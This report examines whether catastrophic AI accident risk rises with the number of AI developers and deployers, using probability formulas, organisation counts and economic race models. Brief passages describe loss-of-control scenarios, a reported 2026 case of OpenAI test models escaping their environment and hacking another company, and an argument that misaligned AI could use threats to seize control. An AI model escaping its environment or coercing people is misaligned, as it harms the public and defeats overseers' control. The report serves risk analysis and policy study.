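# Does the risk of a catastrophic AI accident grow with the number of developers and deployers?

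## The question and the basic arithmetic

A catastrophic AI accident is an event in which an AI system causes harm on a very large scale that no one in the organisation responsible for the system intended. The number of organisations that build powerful AI has grown about fivefold since the start of 2024, and far more organisations run such systems or sell products based on them. Whether this growth makes a catastrophic accident more likely depends partly on how the risks of separate organisations add up, which is a matter of elementary probability. It also depends on how the organisations behave, particularly whether newcomers take as much care as established companies.

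### Accidents and misuse

Writers on AI risk usually separate accidents from misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe accident risks as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and misuse risks as harms from people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. If a terrorist group used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen and released it, that would be misuse, because the system did what its user wanted. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into another company's computers (OpenAI 2026). This was an accident because nobody at OpenAI had wanted it to happen, though the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

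Accidents in this sense include cases in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. In the extreme case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a loss of control scenario, one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, when the danger is obvious and developers have failed to take it seriously. Several people replied that in engineering, calling something an accident doesn't imply that nobody was at fault. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, used the word in its title and assigned a lot of blame. This report uses the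 term in that engineering sense, which covers recklessness as well as bad luck. It also covers the awkward case of someone who tries to seize power with an AI system and loses control of it, because the resulting harm is not what that person intended.

There is no agreed size at which an accident becomes a catastrophe. California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law's list of such incidents includes both misuse, such as expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, and accidents, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Other writers mean something much larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, treats a catastrophe at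 any one company as the end of every company's prospects. This difference in scale affects the arithmetic below.

### Developers and deployers

A developer is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI model. Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability of the day. A deployer runs, adapts or builds on a model that someone else trained. For example, if a bank bases its customer-service assistant on a model from Anthropic, the bank is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer. (SB 53 uses "deploy" differently, to mean that a developer makes its model available to others.) Either kind of organisation can have an accident, but there are far more deployers than developers, so any count of organisations depends heavily on whether it includes deployers.

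### The formula

Let p be the chance that one organisation causes a catastrophic accident in one year, and let N be the number of organisations. The easiest route to the total risk is through the opposite event, a year in which nothing goes wrong. One organisation gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If an accident at one organisation makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply, and all N get through safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one accident is whatever remains:

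P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is 1%, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from any estimate. With three organisations, the chance of a safe year is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.0%, which leaves a 3.0% chance of at least one accident. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one accident rises to 9.6%. The average wait for the first accident would be about 34 years with three organisations and about 10.5 years with ten.

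Both results lie close to N times p, which would give 3% and 10%. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

P = Np − [N(N − 1)/2]p² + …

The first term, Np, is the average number of accidents per year. It overstates the chance of at least one accident because it counts a year with two accidents twice, and the second term corrects for this. When p is small, two accidents in one year are so rare that the correction hardly matters. For ten organisations at 1% each, it lowers the estimate by less than half a percentage point. The correction is much larger when p is large, because Np can exceed 100% and a probability can't. For ten organisations at 10% each, Np is 100%, but the true chance of at least one accident is 65%.

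The same thing happens when the number of organisations doubles. If p is 1%, going from ten to twenty nearly doubles the yearly chance of an accident, from 9.6% to 18.2%. If p is 10%, the chance rises from 65% to 88%. One more organisation adds p(1 − p)^N, which is the chance that the newcomer has an accident in a year when nobody else does. A newcomer therefore adds little where everybody is already very dangerous, because an accident was likely without it.

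Risk grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of developers. Over T years the exponent becomes N × T, so three developers at 1% a year have a 26% chance of at least one accident in a decade, and ten developers have a 63% chance. Exposure can be measured in developer-years, where one developer-year is one developer operating for one year. Ten developers working for one year and one developer working for ten years both amount to ten developer-years, so the formula gives them the same risk. Gan uses a continuous version, in which each moment carries a small hazard, the hazards add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A yearly risk that looks tolerable may look much worse over the working life of an industry.

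### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that every organisation has the same p. If some developers are much more careless than others, we can replace (1 − p)^N with the product of each organisation's own chance of a safe year. A larger group is also more likely to include at least one reckless organisation. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), that one unsafe team wins the race.

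Independence may also not hold, since developers who share a flawed method may fail together. If ten developers always failed together, the risk of an accident would be the same as with one developer.

A third assumption is that p stays the same when N changes, which may not hold if developers compete. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. More rivals could mean more decisions of that kind, although rivals could also monitor one another. The direction of the effect is unclear even in theory. In one version of Gan's model, where each added company brings a fixed hazard, companies may respond to new rivals by slowing down. Total risk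 still rises with each addition from one company to five, but this result depends on the numbers Gan chose and is not a general theorem.

Finally, the formula gives only the probability of at least one accident, which treats a single accident as decisive. This is reasonable for some accidents. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, note that AI systems are easy to copy, so a system that leaks from one organisation could soon spread beyond its developers' control. A sceptic may answer that many accidents would stay local, and that a bad one could frighten everyone else into taking more care. Society could survive several accidents at the scale of SB 53's threshold, so the useful figure for these is the average number of accidents, Np, which keeps rising in a straight line with N.

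### How many organisations there are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes the most direct count of developers. Its June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The figures come from a database described in the OECD's *AIKoD data*. OECD researchers collect the public catalogues of cloud companies, which rent out computing and host AI models for customers, and record which firm developed each model. This method misses models that developers keep to themselves, which can also cause accidents, and it may undercount firms in China, where access to the catalogues is restricted. The true number of developers is therefore probably higher than 47.

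Far fewer developers are at the frontier. The OECD counts those that offer the best performance available at a given price, and finds that their number rose from two to eight over three years. Few developers stay in this group for more than some months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five of the largest users of computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American, so the list leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Output is also concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, attributes 42 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 to three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba).

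A looser definition gives much larger numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) recorded about 60 cloud companies that offered access to AI models and more than 12,000 consumer AI tools, though one firm may own several tools. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but hardly any of these could cause a catastrophe.

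The table applies the formula to some of these counts, first with a yearly accident chance of 1% for each organisation and then with one in a million.

| What counts as one organisation | N | Yearly chance of at least one accident, p = 1% | Same, p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest users of computing power (Epoch AI) | 5 | 4.9% | 0.0005% |
| Developers at the price-performance frontier (OECD) | 8 | 7.7% | 0.0008% |
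| Developers of language models (OECD) | 47 | 37.6% | 0.005% |
| Consumer AI tools (André and colleagues) | 12,000 | almost 100% | 1.2% |

N therefore ranges from five to the thousands depending on what is counted, and the calculated risk changes with it. But p should also differ between rows of the table, since the maker of an image editor is much less dangerous than a company that trains the world's most capable model. The 12,000 tools would carry the same total risk as five developers at 1% each if every tool had a yearly accident chance of about four in a million. No one knows whether the true figure for deployers is higher or lower than that, and a claim about "the number of AI organisations" means little without an estimate of p for the same group.

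N should be the number of organisations able to cause the accident in question. If a catastrophe requires the most capable model in existence, N is about five to ten. If a model a year behind the leaders is enough, N is several dozen. If the danger lies in how deployers connect ordinary models to power grids or banks, N may reach the thousands. SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but according to its preamble, models from companies that are smaller or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

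People take three main positions, depending on their views of p and N. Some think each additional developer adds risk, because it is another place where something can go wrong and another competitor pressing the others to hurry. Others think the risk comes mainly from the leading developers, who reach each dangerous capability first, and that followers add little. A third group thinks several developers are safer than one, because rivals can check each other's work and one organisation's mistake need not decide the outcome.

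## The case that each additional developer adds risk

A new developer raises N in the formula, and the pressure of competition may raise p for every developer. Either effect could exist without the other. The number of developers would matter even if they ignored one another, and a race could be dangerous even if only the winner's system could do harm.

### Draws from an urn

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. Aaron Scher, who writes on AI governance, responded in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Scher borrowed the image of an urn from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on dangerous inventions. In Scher's version, the urn holds a ball for every AGI system somebody could build. Some balls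 are aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned. Building an AGI means drawing a ball. Better safety research improves the mix, but whatever the mix is, more projects mean more draws and a higher chance of drawing at least one misaligned system.

If 5% of the balls are bad, the risk of drawing at least one bad ball is 5% with one draw, 14% with three and 40% with ten. These figures come from the formula in the previous section, with draws in place of organisations.

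More developers would also produce more aligned systems, so the argument needs a further premise, that one misaligned system does more harm than one aligned system can undo. Scher believes this because attack seems easier than defence. Scher expects that a side trying to destroy humanity would beat a side with similar resources trying to protect it. Human bodies are fragile, and AI systems can have backups. An AI system might not need to kill many people, since credible threats against a few could be enough to gain control. Assassins have killed about 8% of American presidents in office, despite their guards. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also look easier to use than to stop. In another comment, Scher suggests that superintelligent AI could compress a century of technological progress into five years. Defenders would then need a timely defence against every lethal invention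 of that century, and having an aligned system three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

These examples support the premise only weakly. Presidential assassinations show that one person is hard to protect, but the American state survived all of them. Scher concedes that killing everyone with today's technology would be very hard. He also concedes that some defences would work, though most of those amount to central control over who may build advanced AI. People who favour several projects reply that additional developers could even help if aligned systems turn out to be good at defence.

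The number of draws depends on how many models are trained, not on how many developers train them. One company may train dozens of models, and five companies that merged and kept training as many as before would draw just as often. Scher wants a controlled process in which people inspect each ball carefully, use any aligned systems for safety research, and draw again only when they are confident of the result. A single project makes this easier because one body can decide to stop, whereas ten projects would all have to stop.

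Scher applies the same arithmetic to the theft of models. Theft is deliberate, but it adds to the risk of accidents because a thief who runs a stolen model becomes another organisation that can lose control of it. In Scher's made-up example, a hacker has a 50% chance of breaking into one central project. With three separate projects, the hacker's effort would be split and the chance might fall to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one successful break-in would be 70%. For three projects to be as secure as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%.

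### Marginal risk

A developer may accept all of this and still think that its own contribution is too small to matter. Writers on AI policy call this contribution marginal risk. The developer estimates how much risk its system adds, given that others are building similar ones, rather than how likely the system is to kill millions of people. David Krueger attacked this reasoning in 2026.

One of Krueger's objections is that nobody accepts such reasoning elsewhere. If a biological laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse it. The arithmetic supports Krueger. One such laboratory would have an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two would have a 21% chance between them, so the second would add nearly as much danger as the first.

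Krueger also doubts that each developer adds only a small risk. Dividing the total risk equally among three to ten frontier developers gives each one between a tenth and a third of it. If the total risk of human extinction were 10%, each developer's share would be between 1% and 3.3%, which is an enormous risk for a company to impose on everyone else.

A limit on marginal risk would be easy to get around as well. A developer could release frequent small improvements instead of occasional large ones, keeping each release under the limit while advancing at the same speed. Even if every developer obeyed the limit, it would not hold down the total risk. If each of ten developers added one percentage point of risk in a month, the total would rise by ten points, and the next month's releases would be judged against that higher level.

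Krueger admits that dividing the total risk by the number of developers overstates what each one adds. If two systems would each have killed everyone, removing one saves nobody, so a third developer could add very little when the total risk is very high. As the formula showed, this correction is large only when the other developers are already very dangerous, and it would be odd to treat a developer's recklessness as more acceptable because its rivals are reckless too. Developers with similar technology may also fail together, which is a second reason the division overstates what each one adds.

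Krueger objects to institutions adopting marginal risk as a standard, because it takes the behaviour of other developers as given when the sensible course would be for all of them to agree to stop. Krueger is not attacking a different defence, which many people who join AI companies would give: they would say they expect their presence to improve the odds of a good outcome.

### How this differs from the unilateralist's curse

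The urn argument resembles a better-known problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. If they all act on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. For example, suppose ten developers have the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

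The calculation is the same as for the urn, but the cause is different. The curse arises because developers disagree about a single action, and the most optimistic one decides for everyone. If all ten judged alike, their number would make no difference. Once one has released the model, a second release changes little. In the urn, each ball is a new system with its own chance of being bad. As Scher points out, ten developers could agree that the risk is exactly 5% per system and still face a 40% chance that at least one system is bad.

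The remedies differ too. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting when others in their group would not. This would not help in the urn case if all ten developers agreed to go ahead, because they would still make ten draws.

### Why a race may lower safety

So far p has stayed the same as N grows. The second half of the case is that competition raises p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this could happen, in which n developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Since only the winner's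 system can cause a disaster, an extra developer does not add another chance of disaster and affects the risk only through competition.

The race also depends on μ and on enmity, e. When μ is high, talent and resources affect the outcome more than cutting corners does. Enmity measures how much a developer minds losing. At e = 0, the developer does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

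The simplest case is the one where no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one developer lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. On the other side, its system is now more dangerous if it wins, which costs it ε/n. Developers keep lowering safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

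s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. That is the model's Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody benefits from changing course alone. The number of developers enters through the cost. With ten developers, each has only one chance in ten of winning, so the danger of its own carelessness counts for only a tenth in its calculation. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, this is 50% with two developers, 67% with three and 80% with five. If μ is 2, two developers are completely safe but five have a 60% risk.

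The calculation changes when all developers know each other's capability. The most capable developer then always wins, and how much safety it keeps depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. That is worthwhile only if winning with safety s − Δ is better than losing, which is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to try to overtake it. The lead is usually smaller when there are more developers, which lowers this limit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the resulting average risk with n developers as 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is smaller than e. In the boundary case where μ and e are both 1, the risk is 67% with two developers and 83% with five.

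In the remaining case, where each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals', having more developers can lower the risk. Weak developers take risks to compensate, while strong ones are more careful, and a strong one is more likely to win when there are more developers. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, going from two developers to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

This exception is narrow. At that level of enmity, five developers are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, when the risk with two is already only about 5%. The benefit also disappears as more developers join. If μ stays at 5, the formula gives a risk of 17% for ten developers, because the pressure to cut corners eventually outweighs the better quality of the winner. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to merge, and think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.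 AI companies publish test results but keep some of their research private, so the real world probably lies between the last two cases.

In the simplest case, the number of developers matters only through en, the product of enmity and the number of developers, so ten developers with enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with enmity of 1. This suggests that lowering enmity could also reduce the danger. Bova and colleagues study a promise by companies to give away much of any enormous profit from AI, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If every company pledged half of its winnings to causes it valued as highly as its own profit, effective enmity would halve, which would offset a doubling in the number of developers.

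### Moving resources from safety to speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, so a newcomer does not bring its own money or researchers, some of whom might work on safety. Each company divides its share of the pool between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI destroys humanity but delays its arrival. When the pool is split among more companies, each spends a larger fraction of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to destroy humanity. Much as in the earlier model, this happens because safety spending matters less to a company that will probably lose the race.

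In the model, there is also a critical number of companies above which they race even though they no longer expect to benefit from achieving AGI and think it will do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a company whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win. Suppose the other companies will create a 30% risk of catastrophe in any case, and one more company could join. Joining would raise the risk to 31%, an increase that is Krueger's marginal risk, and give the company a decent chance of an enormous prize. It might therefore be the company's best choice, even though everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI.

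Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of companies is below the same critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because companies can spend them on precautions as well as speed. Above that number, they make AGI more dangerous. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few companies and reduce it in one with many.

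In this model, a new developer could lower the total risk. The University of Chicago article describes a possible government project that puts safety before speed, which could provide a safer route to AGI and lead private companies to be more cautious.

### One Nth of the hazard

Gan models a race of this kind quantitatively. The race covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. In most of the cases Gan considers, going faster is more dangerous, because safety knowledge builds up over time and a faster developer reaches each level of capability with less of it.

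A developer may go faster than is good for the industry because it bears only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose three developers each have a business worth 100, and one of them can finish a month early by adding one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses. The expected loss is 1 for each business, or 3 in total, but the developer in a hurry counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. With N equal developers, it would count 1/N of the total. Economists call the part it ignores an externality.

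The algebra compares two decisions. Let V be the hazard that the industry would avoid if every developer took one month longer. In the main version of the model, the developers together produce the same hazard at a given speed however many there are, and each accounts for an equal part. If only one of them takes the extra month, the hazard falls by V/N. Delay costs that developer r, the monthly discount rate, because its income comes later. It also loses ground in the contest for commercial leadership, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the part of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. The developer stops speeding up when the two sides balance:

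V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π. With three developers, r is 0.25% and the contest is worth 2.5% a month to each, so each accepts up to 2.75% of added hazard to save a month. If all three do so, V is about 8.3%. A common rule on speed would limit the added hazard to 0.25%, because nobody gains a lead when everyone moves together. V is 5.0% with two developers and 10.6% with four, so the combined risk that developers will accept rises with each addition.

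Two developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, take about 28 months to get through the takeoff period, and have a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three spend 50%, take 18 months, and have a 75% chance. Four or five spend the maximum of 95%, take less than 15 months, and have an 81% chance. If three developers followed a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

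These percentages come from working through a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three developers would spend 50% on research. The 75% is therefore an input, and only the figures for other numbers of developers are results. Four and five developers give the same result because research cannot exceed 95% in the model. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, racing is still much more dangerous than a common rule, which would cut the chance to 3.8%.

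In Gan's main version, five developers are no more dangerous than two at a given speed, so it leaves out the urn. In Gan's other version, each developer brings a fixed hazard, so a newcomer no longer shrinks the hazard from each existing developer. A newcomer still reduces everyone's chance of winning the prize, so beyond a certain number of developers, a month's head start is worth less. Putting Gan's numbers into the formula gives a V of 7.5% for two developers, 8.25% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Developers therefore speed up when a third joins and slow down when a fourth and fifth do.

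The total risk still rises. Three developers have a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. Five developers working at the same speed would have a hazard of 2.31 and a 90% chance. In Gan's scenario the five slow down, which keeps the chance below 90%, but it remains above 75%.

### A model in which the third competitor helps

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion a year before *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the 2025 model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but increase the risk. If any developer crosses an unknown danger threshold, everyone is lost. Otherwise, everyone is safe. The model was inspired by the fear during the Second World War that an atomic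 bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, a danger that would have been the same whoever built the bomb.

A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival loses customers without making the world safer. In equilibrium, all developers have equally loose restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose they can be. That developer gains less from loosening them further when it has many rivals, because one small step is less likely to beat them all. But a catastrophe would be about as bad for it however many others die. The risk is therefore highest with two competitors, and each additional one makes the others more careful. Polborn proves this assuming that no developer would prefer a coin toss between winning and catastrophe to surviving without winning.

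In an example where each extra bit of looseness adds the same amount of risk, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

where π is now the value of winning compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and α is how strongly customers favour the most powerful product. If π is 0.1 and α is 3, the chance is 6.7% with two developers, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If α is 30, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. These are the safest equilibria. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because nobody can prevent a catastrophe by being careful alone.

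Even here a single developer is safest, because with no rival to beat it would stay at a level with no risk. The benefit of a third developer also depends on it being no keener to win than the first two. If it values winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe with α at 3 rises from 6.7% to 22%, because everyone follows the most reckless competitor. A larger group is more likely to include a developer like this.

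The shared threshold matters just as much, because it means that ten equally restricted systems are either all safe or all dangerous, so ten are no riskier than one. If each system could instead fail separately and the developers kept the same restrictions, two developers at 6.7% each would have a combined risk of 13%, and ten at 2.6% each would have 23%. These figures show how easily separate failures could outweigh the extra care, but they are not a result of Polborn's model, since developers might choose other restrictions in that situation.

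### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The table shows the chance of catastrophe in several of these calculations. The inputs are illustrative and differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and inputs | 2 developers | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, nobody knows any capability (μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each knows only its own (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.25% | 1.3% |
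| Gan, fixed industry hazard at a given speed | 53% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Polborn (π = 0.1, α = 3) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

The safest conclusion from these models is that a developer without rivals has less reason to take risks than one with rivals. All of them support it, but they also assume that the lone developer understands the danger and wants to avoid it. They leave out any help rivals might give one another, such as finding each other's mistakes.

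The claim that each additional competitor makes all the others more reckless has much less support. It holds in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and in the main version of Gan's model. It fails in Polborn's model and, beyond three developers, in the version of Gan's model with a fixed hazard for each developer. The claim that total risk rises is a little better supported, because the extra chances of an accident can outweigh any extra care developers take. Whether they do depends mainly on how independent the developers' failures are.

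The reward for being first can matter more than the number of developers. In Gan's scenario with three developers, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, while removing one developer lowers it only to 53%. In the extreme case, where every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and Gan finds that any number of developers would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and hold some findings back, so part of the race would remain.

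The models differ on how much one careful developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable promise to go slowly can lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's scenario, if one of three developers slows to the pace of a common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In Polborn's model, one developer's caution achieves nothing because the risk depends on whoever is least careful.

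For the race, N counts only the developers with a real chance of winning, far fewer than the 47 that make language models. A developer far behind the leaders may add a draw from the urn without putting much pressure on the others. How far behind it must be for that to hold depends on how decisive a head start is. With Gan's numbers, a developer a year behind two evenly matched rivals would still have about a 17% chance of winning, which may be enough to keep the leaders rushing.

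## The case that the risk lies mainly with the leaders

The formula gives every organisation the same p, but developers do not all face the same dangers at the same time. The first developer to reach a new capability cannot learn from anyone else's accidents with it. A developer that reaches it a year later may know what went wrong and have a safeguard that others have tested, and the rest of the world has had a year to prepare. On this view, counting 47 developers as equal sources of risk makes the total far too high.

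Suppose the first developer to reach some capability has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident with it, and each of 46 followers has a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one accident is then 5.5%, compared with 37.6% if all 47 had a 1% chance. Most of the 5.5% still comes from the followers because there are so many of them. For the first developer to account for more than half of the risk, each follower would have to be more than 46 times safer. If the leaders are instead the eight developers that the OECD places at the price-performance frontier, the other 39 need only be about five times safer. The argument therefore depends on how much safer it is for a developer to reach a capability later.

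### Why the same companies arrive first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that capabilities spread as training gets cheaper, because chips improve and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year (the access effect). Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect).

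The same progress that lets a small company copy last year's best model also lets the richest company train a better one. By the time followers reach one dangerous capability, the leaders may have found another. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others and kept many of their algorithms secret, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors would address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

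Followers can, however, catch up completely where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits. Some specialised models also need little computing power, so a small developer could be the first to encounter a danger in such a field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

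### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining a capability and widely available models matching it. During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner thinks that trying to keep a given level of capability from them permanently will fail, because reaching that level gets cheaper every year. She would rather use the buffer to strengthen the computer security of power grids and other vital services, watch for disease outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. Delaying the public release of new capabilities by some months would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what is coming.

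*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, partly because AI's spread becomes harder to control as the number of developers grows.

Toner says the argument covers misuse but not loss of control. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of powerful tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. Some defences against misuse would also help against accidents. For example, well-protected hospital computers are harder for an AI system to break into, whether a criminal is directing it or it has escaped from a test. But a hospital cannot fix a flaw in how a developer trains its models. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years.

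### Letting a rival go first

If coming second is safer, a developer might choose to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release a new AI system now or later. A firm's system is unsafe with probability λ, and an unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is released. A safe system earns its firm 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm L in liability. If both firms release at once, each earns or owes half as much.

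A firm that waits can test its own system, which detects an unsafe one with probability β, and can also see what happened to its rival. How much it learns from the rival depends on ρ, the correlation between the safety of the two systems. If ρ = 0, the rival's outcome tells the firm nothing about its own system, and if ρ = 1, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The disadvantage of waiting is that a rival whose early release proves safe keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

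In one example, ρ is 1, λ is 60%, L is 1, both periods count equally, and one firm has decided to release now. If the other firm also releases now, it has a 40% chance of earning ½ in each of two periods and a 60% chance of losing ½, so its expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If it waits, it enters only after the rival's system has proved safe, and its expected payoff is 0.4 × (1 − k). Waiting is better when k is 60%, because the payoff is 0.16, but when k is 90% the payoff falls to 0.04 and the firm rushes.

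Whether either firm wants to go first also depends on how good the tests are. The model's formulas give these results for the same case:

| Early firm's market share, k | Share of unsafe systems that tests catch, β | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | One releases early and the other waits to see what happens |
| 60% | 90% | Both wait and test |
| 90% | 60% | Both release early |
| 90% | 90% | Both release early, though each would earn more if both waited |

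In the first row, the early firm can expect 0.04 and the one that waits 0.16, so following is four times as profitable as leading. In the last row, each firm can expect 0.10 but would get 0.14 if both waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

Similarity between the systems makes a rival's experience more informative, but it can also give a firm more reason to hurry. If the firm's own system turns out to be safe, its rival's probably will too, so the firm can expect competition and will want a head start. A firm may also rush only because it expects the other to. With perfect tests and k at 90%, the example has two equilibria, one where both firms rush and one where both wait.

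The model has only two firms, so we can't use it to predict the effect of adding a third. It assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm, but a firm could not do this with a system that had escaped its control. It also assumes that everyone finds out whether a released system was safe. If a developer hid a near miss, its rival could not learn from it.

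### How long the lag is

Most measurements of the diffusion lag compare closed models, which developers keep on computers they control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many standard tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

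The lag seems longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills in October 2026, and at about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

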